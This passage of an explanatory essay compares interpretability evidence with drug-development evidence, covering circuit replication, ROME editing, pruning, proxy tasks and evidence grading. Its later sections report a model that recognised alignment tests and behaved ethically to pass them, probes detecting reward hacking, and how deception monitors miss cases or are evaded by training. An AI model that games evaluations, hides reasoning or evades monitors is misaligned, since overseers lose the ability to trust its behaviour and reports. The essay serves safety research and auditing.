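Geneticists face a similar problem in Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited variants as natural experiments to infer that a protein causes a disease. The review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* lists three assumptions behind this inference, and each has a counterpart in patching.

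| Mendelian randomisation | Patching |
|---|---|
| The variant strongly affects the protein or other exposure | The swapped value differs between the two inputs |
| Nothing else, such as a neighbouring variant, explains the association | The inputs differ only in the concept under test |
| The variant affects the disease only through the exposure | The swap affects the output only through the route the network normally uses |

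Using the CETP variants described earlier to test HDL cholesterol breaks the third assumption, because the variants also lower LDL cholesterol. Patching along (h2 + h3)/√2 also breaks it, because the patch changes the output through the dormant unit h3.

The LDL route is active in everyone who carries the variant, so it is part of normal biology and geneticists can look for it in other data. The route through h3, however, is active only because of the patch, so data from the unpatched network can't reveal it. A patched state may also be one that the network could never reach by itself, whereas every variant in a genetic study comes from a living person.

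A further problem with distributed alignment search is that it chooses a direction because that direction changes the output. This is like searching the genome for the variant that best predicts a disease and then concluding that it works through the chosen protein. Geneticists normally choose a variant because it affects the exposure, here the protein, and only then check whether it is associated with the disease.

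Patching lets interpretability researchers test much of what geneticists have to assume. Geneticists cannot switch off a variant's other effects to see what remains, but researchers working on a network can hold attention fixed, patch a single connection or swap the whole component, then measure how much of the effect is left.

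## Replication across analysts, methods and models

In most of the experiments described so far, one team analysed one model in one way. Drug companies learned the risk of relying on such results when they repeated published experiments and could not reproduce most of the findings. Repeating an analysis of a neural network is much cheaper. People use "replication" for four different checks, each of which can rule out a different mistake.

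| Check | What changes | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same analysis | Random elements, such as which prompts the analyst drew | A coding slip or a lucky sample |
| Varying defensible choices | Settings on which competent analysts differ | A result that depends on one analyst's settings |
| Using a different method | The assumptions behind the test | An artefact of the original method |
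| Testing new prompts or models | The inputs or the network | A result that holds only in the original setting |

A result that passes one check may still fail another. Patching along (h2 + h3)/√2, the misleading direction in the toy network, flips the output every time, so a rerun always succeeds. Steering along it also works, but this agreement adds little evidence because both methods act through the dormant unit h3. Setting h2 and h3 to 0 leaves the output unchanged, which exposes the mistake. A second method is most useful when it would fail for different reasons than the first.

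### Rerunning an analysis on fresh data

Automated circuit discovery scores the connections in a network, known as edges, and keeps those that seem to matter for a task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the resulting circuit depends on the sample of prompts. They used three tasks and three models, GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each combination they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed. Statisticians call this a bootstrap. They then compared the circuits in pairs:

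overlap = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in at least one of them)

The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges across both, so two circuits of 10 edges with 5 in common overlap by 5/15, or 0.33. The average overlap was 0.56 with bootstrap samples, 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts, which may be why bootstrapping gave the least stable circuits. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its average bootstrap overlap is above 0.8.

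Some of this instability comes from the model. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of each edge had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. More prompts would make the averages more precise, but an average can still hide real differences between prompts.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a way to put error bars on scores such as patching recovery. If every score lies between 0 and 1 and the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, a standard 95% confidence interval is

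average score ± √(ln 40 / 2n)

For 2,000 tests, this margin is ±0.030. But researchers often watch the results come in and stop when the score looks good, which makes them more likely to report a score that is high by chance. Asiaee's intervals remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest version is wider, at ±0.070 for 2,000 tests. Another version adapts to how much the scores vary, and it gave about ±0.005 for circuits that perform the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small. With this version, 357 tests were enough to certify that a circuit of 13 attention heads has an average recovery of at least 0.95.

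The guarantee covers the average score over the inputs and interventions the researcher declares, and declaring different ones can change the result greatly. In a test on handwritten digits, one simplified network matched the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when that chance was 50%.

The guarantee does not cover whether the score measures the right thing. Patching along (h2 + h3)/√2 gives a recovery of 1 on every input, so Asiaee's method would certify it. A circuit of only three heads also passed the 0.95 threshold, so the certificate cannot show which circuit is the mechanism. Asiaee also caps recovery at 1, so a circuit that overshoots gets a perfect score. A researcher who picks the best of many candidates needs wider intervals to account for the search.

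### Varying the choices that analysts make

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of those systems. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst, given the same system and software, would have written something incompatible. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this would happen for circuits that perform the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small.

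The study combined the options for seven choices, including how to score edges, how to ablate them and which metric to judge the circuit by. Every option came from a published implementation. One edge-scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold for inclusion, and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how widely the circuit spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale then calculated the flip rate, the chance that two specifications picked at random give different claims:

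F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of specifications, n_c is the number that give claim c, and the sum runs over all the claims. If three analysts say "early layers" and two say "late layers", then F = 1 − (3·2 + 2·1)/(5·4) = 0.6. This matches a direct count, since six of the ten pairs of analysts disagree.

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%, and the maximum possible with nine different claims was about 89%. The most common claim, which 41% of specifications led to, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in early layers. Another 28% led to the claim that it depends on a sparse circuit in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Mahale proposes that a claim is fit to file only if a large enough share of specifications lead to it, and the lowest threshold in the study was 80%.

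Fixing one choice still left the flip rate high. It fell to 59.4% when Mahale compared only specifications with the same metric, and fixing any other single choice left it above 70%. Fixing the sample of prompts barely changed it, so the analysts in this exercise would have disagreed even with identical data.

Circuit size mattered more. In the example with five analysts, suppose the three who said "early" had all kept large circuits and the two who said "late" had kept small ones. The flip rate would be 60% overall but 0% among circuits of equal size. Mahale compared circuits of equal size and also removed size from the claim, so that only the dominant layers counted, and the flip rate fell to 27.1%.

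However, that average includes many pairs that had little chance of disagreeing. More than a third of the circuits had 5,000 or 10,000 edges, and all of these gave the same claim. Without them, Mahale's figures for each size imply a flip rate of about 45% among circuits of equal size. (This calculation leaves the size category in the claim, which makes little difference, since the overall rate at equal size is then 27.5%.)

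The circuits contain real information, since their flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for randomly chosen sets of edges of the same size. The advantage came from circuits of up to 200 edges. Above that, random sets looked more stable, but only because a large random set touches almost every component and so nearly always leads to the same claim.

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has planned a smaller repeat on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared. Half of the surviving claims came from one of the four metrics, because far fewer circuits passed the threshold under the other three. The study also gives every published option equal weight, although research on ablation gives reasons to prefer some methods to others. If researchers agreed to drop the weakest options, the flip rate might fall considerably.

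### Fixing the analysis in advance

An analyst with thousands of specifications to choose from can report the one that gives the neatest story, perhaps without noticing. Preregistration guards against this. Before seeing the results, the researcher publishes a dated plan that states the analysis and what would count for or against the claim. Mahale preregistered and also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. A log recorded every later change and whether Mahale had already seen the result it affected.

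A preregistered analysis can still be flawed. Mahale's plan compared the discovered circuits with random ones without separating them by size, which made the discovered circuits look less stable than random (73.2% against 67.7%). Comparing circuits of equal size reversed the result. Mahale reports both analyses and explains why the planned one misleads, so readers can judge the change.

Preregistration would not have lowered the flip rate either. Two analysts could each preregister a defensible plan, follow it exactly and reach opposite conclusions.

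### Whether only one explanation is right

Analysts might also disagree because several explanations fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In it, they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

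They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for units that could represent each algorithm's variables. They found that 159 ways of matching variables to units passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm.

The number of circuits overstates the number of mechanisms. In the toy network, h1 alone gives the right output, but so do h1 with h2, h1 with h3, and all three together, so one mechanism produces four perfect circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit solves the problem there, but Méloux and colleagues report that it did not single out one explanation in their networks. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed an intervention test and support two different algorithms.

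It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. But networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, and language models learn a vast number of tasks.

Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is to predict or control behaviour. But two explanations can give the same predictions on every input tested so far and different predictions on a new one, which matters a great deal if someone relies on either explanation to judge whether a model is safe.

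### Different circuits, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides the best evidence that disagreement between circuits can be harmless. In its word-copying task, the model saw a sequence of unrelated words, then the first few again, and had to give the word that had followed them the first time. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying how common the words were and repeating each extraction three times with fresh words.

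In the largest model, circuits for equally common words had an average overlap of only 0.39, but the circuits were interchangeable in use. Across the five models, a circuit's average accuracy on the test data from another repeat was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own test data. In every model but the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five word-frequency conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models to use two different rules and confirmed that the same tests could distinguish them.

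Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* were not interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on only 60% of sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. Since they cannot do the task, they are little help in judging whether successful circuits share a mechanism. The largest circuits reached 95% accuracy and 92% agreement. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of sentences. A kappa near zero then means only that the circuits' few errors fall on different sentences.

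The difference in discovery methods may explain much of the conflict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mainly used ACDC, which tests each edge by patching it, while Mahale used faster approximations. In the copying study, circuits found with one of these approximations recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. Mahale's result is therefore a good reason to distrust a claim that rests on one such analysis, but much weaker evidence that GPT-2 Small has no stable mechanism for the task.

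The copying study also examined the network's weights, a method that does not depend on patching. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. To do this, it needs information from another head that attends to the previous token. Heads with the induction pattern were more strongly connected to such previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers were. An artefact of patching cannot explain this result, so it supports the proposed mechanism more than another patching experiment would.

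### Findings that recur in other models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls it "universality" when several models develop the same features and circuits. If universality were common, a finding in a small open model would be useful evidence about larger ones.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, provide some of the best evidence that circuit findings can generalize across models. They traced circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens of training. The name movers of the indirect object circuit appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, about when the models learned the task. Individual heads gained and lost these roles later in training, but the overall algorithm stayed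 the same and tended to be similar across model sizes.

Tigges and colleagues found that one component works differently in Pythia than in GPT-2 Small. The heads that suppress the right name in GPT-2 Small have counterparts in Pythia that suppress the wrong name, which helps the model answer correctly. Anyone who assumed that these heads have the same effect in both models would have predicted that they hurt Pythia's performance.

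Whether a finding replicates across models also depends on what counts as the same component. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five possible criteria: components in two models may do the same job, appear at the same point in training, occupy the same position, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to similar structures in the weights. Trott looked for previous-token heads in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine training runs per size, each using a different random seed.

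The timing was consistent. A curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. The heads' positions varied more. The claim that models of this type develop a previous-token head early in training therefore replicates well, but a claim about a particular head in a particular layer may not. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) draws a similar distinction for sparse autoencoders, whose individual features depend on the random seed but occupy reproducible subspaces.

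All the Pythia models share a design and training data, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between model families. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers have found induction heads and several other types of head in multiple language models, but describes the overall evidence on circuits as mixed. In one case, networks trained on the same abstract algebra problem developed different circuits when they started from different random weights.

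Some evidence also suggests that models share features. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of several models into a common format and trains one sparse autoencoder on the result. On the same text, two models shared roughly 24 of their 32 active features, even when one of the models was not used to train the autoencoder. Some of this agreement may come from the translation, since its purpose is to make the models comparable.

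The components that recur most reliably are simple and help predict text, which almost every language model learns to do. Refusal depends more on the later training that each developer designs, so there is less reason to expect its mechanism to be the same in every model.

### Standards for auditing

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes a dispute about how networks learn the kind of algebra problem in that counterexample. Two peer-reviewed papers reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. A third later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare their results directly.

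Lan and colleagues propose an online platform to settle such disputes sooner, where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that would not fill a paper. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines, much as medical researchers developed the GRADE system for rating the quality of evidence. Another tool would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If later work showed that an ablation method was misleading, for example, the tool could alert everyone relying on a circuit found with that method.

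They want the guidelines to be minimal and easy to revise, partly because passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is. Nobody has yet shown that the platform would work, and ordinary publication did eventually resolve the dispute they use as their main example. But waiting does more harm when a company or regulator has to act on a claim before a third paper appears.

Software can make some of these checks routine. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, measures how much the circuits found on resampled datasets overlap and compares them with random circuits of the same size. Mahale's results suggest that a guideline should also include testing the claim under several defensible settings.

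## Testing whether a finding predicts and works in use

A finding that holds up across analysts and models may still have no practical use. CETP inhibitors reliably raised HDL cholesterol, but the rise seems to have done little for patients. Drug developers could discover this because their trials also counted heart attacks and deaths. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on a comparable outcome to measure.

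### What could serve as an outcome

A good outcome is one that people want for its own sake, or close to it, and that a mistaken finding should usually fail to produce. The table gives three candidates, each of which can become a misleading surrogate, much as HDL cholesterol did.

| Outcome | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction about new inputs, fixed in advance, comes true | Naming the prompts on which a model will stop refusing | Anybody might have predicted the same without looking inside the network |
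| An intervention beats simple alternatives at a practical task | Correcting a false belief with less damage than ordinary retraining | The intervention may work by a route unrelated to the finding |
| A monitor or audit finds real problems in a deployed model | Catching an agent that cheats on its task | Nobody knows how many problems it missed |

*Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains models to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit, runs a test of the first type by scoring the finished circuits on sealed test data. In 91 of 96 runs, the circuit's accuracy stayed within a set tolerance of the original model's, and the other five missed that tolerance by a median of 0.009. Sealed data prevent researchers from tuning a circuit to the test. But if the sealed examples resemble the ones used to find the circuit, a pass gives little assurance about unfamiliar inputs. *Many Circuits,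 One Mechanism* cites earlier work in which circuits did poorly on examples chosen to make them fail.

Predicting behaviour is also a weak test of a causal claim. In the toy network, a researcher who wrongly believes that h2 drives the output will still predict y correctly on every new input, because h2 always equals x. The researcher will discover the mistake only by testing a prediction about an intervention, such as that setting h2 to −1 when x = +1 will make y = −1. Predictions need a baseline too. If a researcher correctly predicts 90 of 100 refusals from a model's activations, and a colleague who has only read the prompts predicts 88, the activations added almost nothing.

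### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that changes one fact in a language model by editing the weights of one MLP layer. They chose the layer with causal tracing, a form of patching. A model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher restores the original activations at one place in the network. The tracing effect is the patching recovery score for the probability of the right answer, so it is 0.5 if half of the lost probability returns. A large effect suggests that the restored activations carry the fact, so it seems natural to edit there.

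Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already predicted correctly. They used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers and scored each edit by how much it raised that answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

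These figures make the failure look slightly worse than it was, because ROME worked almost everywhere. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The wider tests, in which Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on several other problems, including erasing or strengthening a fact, are more convincing. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most on an artificial problem designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to produce the right answer despite the noise.

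Causal tracing may still be right about where the network carries a fact, despite this result. An edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply, just as pushing h3 changes the toy network's output although h3 carries nothing in normal use. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the network stores a fact, though many earlier papers relied on it as a check. Tracing may also have helped in choosing which token to edit at. It highlighted the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

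### Using circuits to change a model

A circuit's recovery score might predict practical success better than causal tracing did. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which introduced CircuitKIT, reports three tests of this from a larger audit.

The first was pruning, which shrinks a model by removing its least important parts. They removed 30% of the attention heads and MLP blocks from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using a different method each time to decide which parts mattered least. They then tested each pruned model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the full model scores 75.5%. The table also gives each pruned model's perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better). The full model's perplexity is 11.

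| Method of ranking components | Type | Share of accuracy kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | standard pruning | 102.7% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | circuit | 98.6% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | circuit | 92.7% | 56 |
| EAP | circuit | 86.6% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | circuit | 57.1% | 36 |
| Random | control | 51.9% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | circuit | 50.2% | 1,407 |
| Size of weights | standard pruning | 50.1% | 3,335 |

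The best circuit method nearly matched Taylor, a standard method that estimates how much the model's error would grow if each part were removed. The worst did no better than random choice. Across ten ranking methods, those with higher recovery scores from patching tended to leave the model less accurate after pruning (rank correlation −0.78).

That correlation is less reliable than it looks because it comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues say that its sign changes across tasks in the larger audit. Several methods also had almost the same accuracy, about 38%, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. The order among those methods means very little, but a rank correlation treats small differences in accuracy the same as large ones. The data support the modest conclusion that nobody should choose a pruning method by its patching score, but not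 the stronger claim that better circuits make worse guides to pruning.

One likely reason is that patching leaves the components outside the circuit running on values from another input, whereas pruning deletes them. The results of the second test, quantisation, fit this explanation. Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, which adds small errors, and the test used each ranking method to choose which components to keep at higher precision. Patching scores did not clearly predict the remaining accuracy (correlation 0.23, p = 0.55). Scores from zero, mean or similar ablation predicted it better (0.73, p = 0.031), but this result needs repeating because the test covered only nine ranking methods and several correlations were tested.

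The third test was fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow task. Seth and colleagues updated only the 30% of components that a circuit-finding method ranked highest and froze the rest. For comparison, they also updated a random 30% or the whole model. Across 16 combinations of method and model, updating the highest-ranked components gave an average accuracy 0.1 percentage points lower than updating random ones, which amounts to no difference.

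Fine-tuning the whole model raised its perplexity on ordinary text from 11 to between 14 and 22, while fine-tuning only the circuit kept it between about 12 and 14. Fine-tuning a random 30% of the model kept perplexity just as low, so the benefit came from freezing most of the model. Without this random control, a team would probably have credited the circuit with protecting the model's general abilities.

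A refusal circuit in a small Qwen model recovered 85% of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests when the rest of the network was patched, but it leaned towards complying with harmful requests when the rest was set to zero. A developer who relied on the 85% figure and stripped the model down to that circuit could have removed the refusal behaviour they meant to keep.

### Sparse autoencoders and proxy tasks

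*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders but later gave them lower priority. The team had judged progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations from a given number of features. New designs reduced the reconstruction error, but the team could not say how small it had to be for an autoencoder to be useful, or what the autoencoder would be useful for.

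The researchers learned more by testing practical predictions. They had expected a probe built from a few interpretable features to perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Results on unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model, were similarly poor. These results agree with Kantamneni's comparison on 113 datasets, but the two studies are not independent because Engels worked on both. Sparse autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that represent whether a model knows facts about a person or place.

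Nanda and colleagues recommend judging research by proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal researchers cannot yet test directly. Success on a good proxy task would make you believe you were closer to the real goal. In an example they give, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. A proxy task can also test a falsifiable prediction. For instance, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests.

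They also advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and adding complexity only when those fail. In AxBench, for example, prompting outperformed every form of steering. An intervention that changes behaviour by 20 percentage points is a useful discovery if prompting achieves 5, but it has little practical value if prompting achieves 40 with fewer resources.

Proxy tasks can fail as HDL cholesterol did. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss a model that deceives more subtly. The more effort researchers put into raising a benchmark score, the more likely they are to exploit quirks like this one. Nanda and colleagues recommend regularly looking for cases where performance on the proxy doesn't match progress on the real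 goal, and changing the proxy when such cases appear.

A finding can fail a proxy task and still be true. Some true findings about networks will have no use yet, and a field that dropped all of them might lose discoveries that would have mattered later. Practical failure is most informative about a causal claim when the claim implied success. For example, a claim that a component produces refusal needs at least some revision if removing the component on new prompts leaves refusal unchanged. The claim may survive if the only failure is that the component is a poor place to fine-tune.

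### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Nanda and colleagues take their leading example of useful interpretability from another company, Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. An Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey then subtracted a steering direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

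This is a better outcome than most, because the finding changed the result of an audit that people cared about. It also took little work, since the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better.

However, the 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Steering removed only part of the awareness, and the rate might have been higher if it had removed all of it. Steering might also have caused some of the misbehaviour by disturbing the model in other ways, in which case the true rate would be lower. Nanda and colleagues call this second possibility a core difficulty of such work. Steering with a random direction, or with one built from scrambled labels, would help to rule it out.

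Even an imprecise result can be useful here. An auditor deciding whether to trust a score of 0% mainly needs to know whether the score depends on the model recognising the test, which requires less precision than estimating a rate for deployment.

### Monitors and audits

Anthropic has since moved more of its interpretability research towards uses like this. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now favours work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months over its older aim of explaining networks fully. Part of the reason is that developers can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable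 enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so a low reconstruction error is again only a surrogate.

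The better evidence comes from a benchmark in which AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and some succeeded even without access to the data that had made the model misaligned. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also pointed to cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with independent methods. The benchmark has known answers, which makes success easy to score, but problems that researchers plant may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. The audit's cases are real, but its success is harder to score because nobody has a full list of what there was to find.

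Monitors in deployment have the same gap. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work.

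The earlier example of a deception monitor shows how hard this is to measure. In a million answers, of which 100 were deceptive, the monitor flagged 10,094 and caught 95. A company running it would know how many flags turned out to be correct, but it would not know that there were only 100 deceptive answers in total. Suppose its reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen answers that the monitor did not flag and find no deception. The true rate among unflagged answers could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate a sample of 1,000 would contain no deceptive answers about 5% of the time:

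(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At that rate, the 989,906 unflagged answers would include nearly 3,000 missed cases. The company could not tell whether its monitor was catching 95% of deceptive answers or 3%.

Reviewers can narrow this range by checking the answers that come closest to triggering the monitor, using a second monitor that works differently, or planting known cases. None of these fully replaces a large random sample. The number of alarms can also be a misleading measure of success. If developers train a model to avoid setting off its monitor, the alarms may stop because the model has learned to evade detection.

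### An outcome study for interpretability

No published study appears to have estimated relative success for different kinds of interpretability evidence, such as how much more often claims succeed when they rest on ablation than when they rest on a probe. Hase and colleagues and Seth and colleagues come closest, because both test whether a score predicts a practical result. But they compare layers or ranking methods within a few models, so their results cannot provide such an estimate.

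Researchers could run such a study now. They would first collect claims in a public register, recording the component, behaviour and model for each, along with a prediction specific enough to fail. People who do not know the later results would then grade the evidence for each claim. After a fixed period, a separate team that does not know the grades would test every claim in the same way. For example, it might check whether the named intervention changes the behaviour on new prompts in the model's next version, by at least the predicted amount and by more than prompting does.

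The team would have to follow up every claim, including those that nobody found interesting enough to use. Otherwise the study would share a weakness of the drug data, where companies may have advanced some programmes because they believed in the evidence. The team would also need to define success in advance and report an odds ratio alongside relative success, since a change in the base rate can shrink relative success even if the evidence stays the same.

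To see how many claims this takes, suppose that 20% of claims with weaker evidence succeed and 40% of those with stronger evidence do, a relative success of 2. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96·√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.2, p₂ is 0.4 and p is their average, 0.3. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation is

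n = (1.270 + 0.531)² / 0.04 ≈ 81.1

which rounds up to 82 claims per group, or 164 in total. A smaller difference needs a much larger study. Telling 20% from 30% takes about 294 claims per group.

Claims from one paper tend to succeed or fail together because they share a model, a method and a team, and this raises the required number of claims again. Joshi and colleagues found 186 claims in 50 papers, or nearly four per paper. If the outcomes of claims from the same paper have a correlation of 0.1, and those claims mostly receive the same grade, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1)·0.1 = 1.3, to about 107 per group.

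Even then, the estimate would be rough. If 16 of 82 claims succeeded in the weaker group and 33 of 82 in the stronger one, relative success would be about 2.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.4 before adjusting for claims that are related to each other. This would be enough to show that stronger evidence predicts success, but not to rank kinds of evidence whose true relative success is similar. Minikel's estimate for genetic support was much more precise because it drew on thousands of programmes.

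Careful teams may both run stricter tests and choose better candidates, so a simple comparison could overstate how much the tests help. Interpretability researchers can avoid this problem by running every test on every claim, whoever proposed it, and then checking which results best predict success. Drug developers mostly can't do this. A first study might take only as long as developers need to release new versions of the models.

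## A graded scale for interpretability claims

A study of which interpretability claims succeed would need a scale for grading the evidence for each claim before its outcome is known. Several researchers have proposed such a scale, or something close to it. Most of them borrow from medicine, where doctors have long had to choose treatments based on evidence of very uneven quality.

### Two models from medicine

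The statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped link smoking to lung cancer, asked in *The Environment and Disease* (1965) when an association between an illness and people's surroundings is enough to conclude that one causes the other. He listed nine considerations: the strength of the association, its consistency across studies, its specificity, whether the supposed cause comes first, whether more exposure brings more disease, biological plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experimental evidence and analogy.

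Hill refused to turn these into rules because each has exceptions. For example, milk once spread scarlet fever, diphtheria and typhoid, so requiring a cause to produce only one disease would have wrongly excluded milk. He asked instead whether any other explanation fits the facts as well as cause and effect.

Epidemiologists have since found some of Bradford Hill's considerations weaker than they look. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) points out that confounding can easily produce a dose-response relationship. If people in crowded housing drink more and also catch more tuberculosis, tuberculosis will rise with drinking even if alcohol has no effect on it. The paper also suggests replacing specificity, because few causes have only one effect, with negative controls, which are exposures or outcomes that should show no association unless something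 is confounding the study.

GRADE, which the World Health Organization and many other bodies use, comes closer to a scale. *GRADE* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008) describes four levels of evidence: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high, because random assignment should make the groups alike apart from the treatment. Observational studies start at low. Raters then lower the rating for flawed studies, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, likely reporting bias, or indirectness, such as a surrogate outcome. They can raise the rating of observational evidence for a very large effect or a dose-response relationship, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

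Hormone replacement therapy shows why grading evidence matters. For a decade, organisations advised doctors to encourage it after menopause, largely to protect the heart. The evidence was observational and inconsistent, so its GRADE rating would have been very low. Randomised trials later found no protection and possibly some harm. Guyatt and colleagues concede that quality is a continuum and that any set of categories is partly arbitrary, but they think the added clarity justifies using categories.

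GRADE's reasons for upgrading evidence are less useful for networks. In the toy network, the effect of pushing h3 grows linearly with the size of the push, even though the network never uses h3. Large effects are no better a guide, since swapping a learned direction often has a larger effect than swapping everything that contains it.

### Four proposals for interpretability

The simplest proposal is to match each claim to a level of Pearl's ladder. Joshi and colleagues place probing on the level of association, and steering, ablation and patching on the level of intervention. Researchers using their checklist state which level their method reaches and which level their claim needs. If the two don't match, they strengthen the method or weaken the claim. They also state which alternatives remain and where the claim stops applying.

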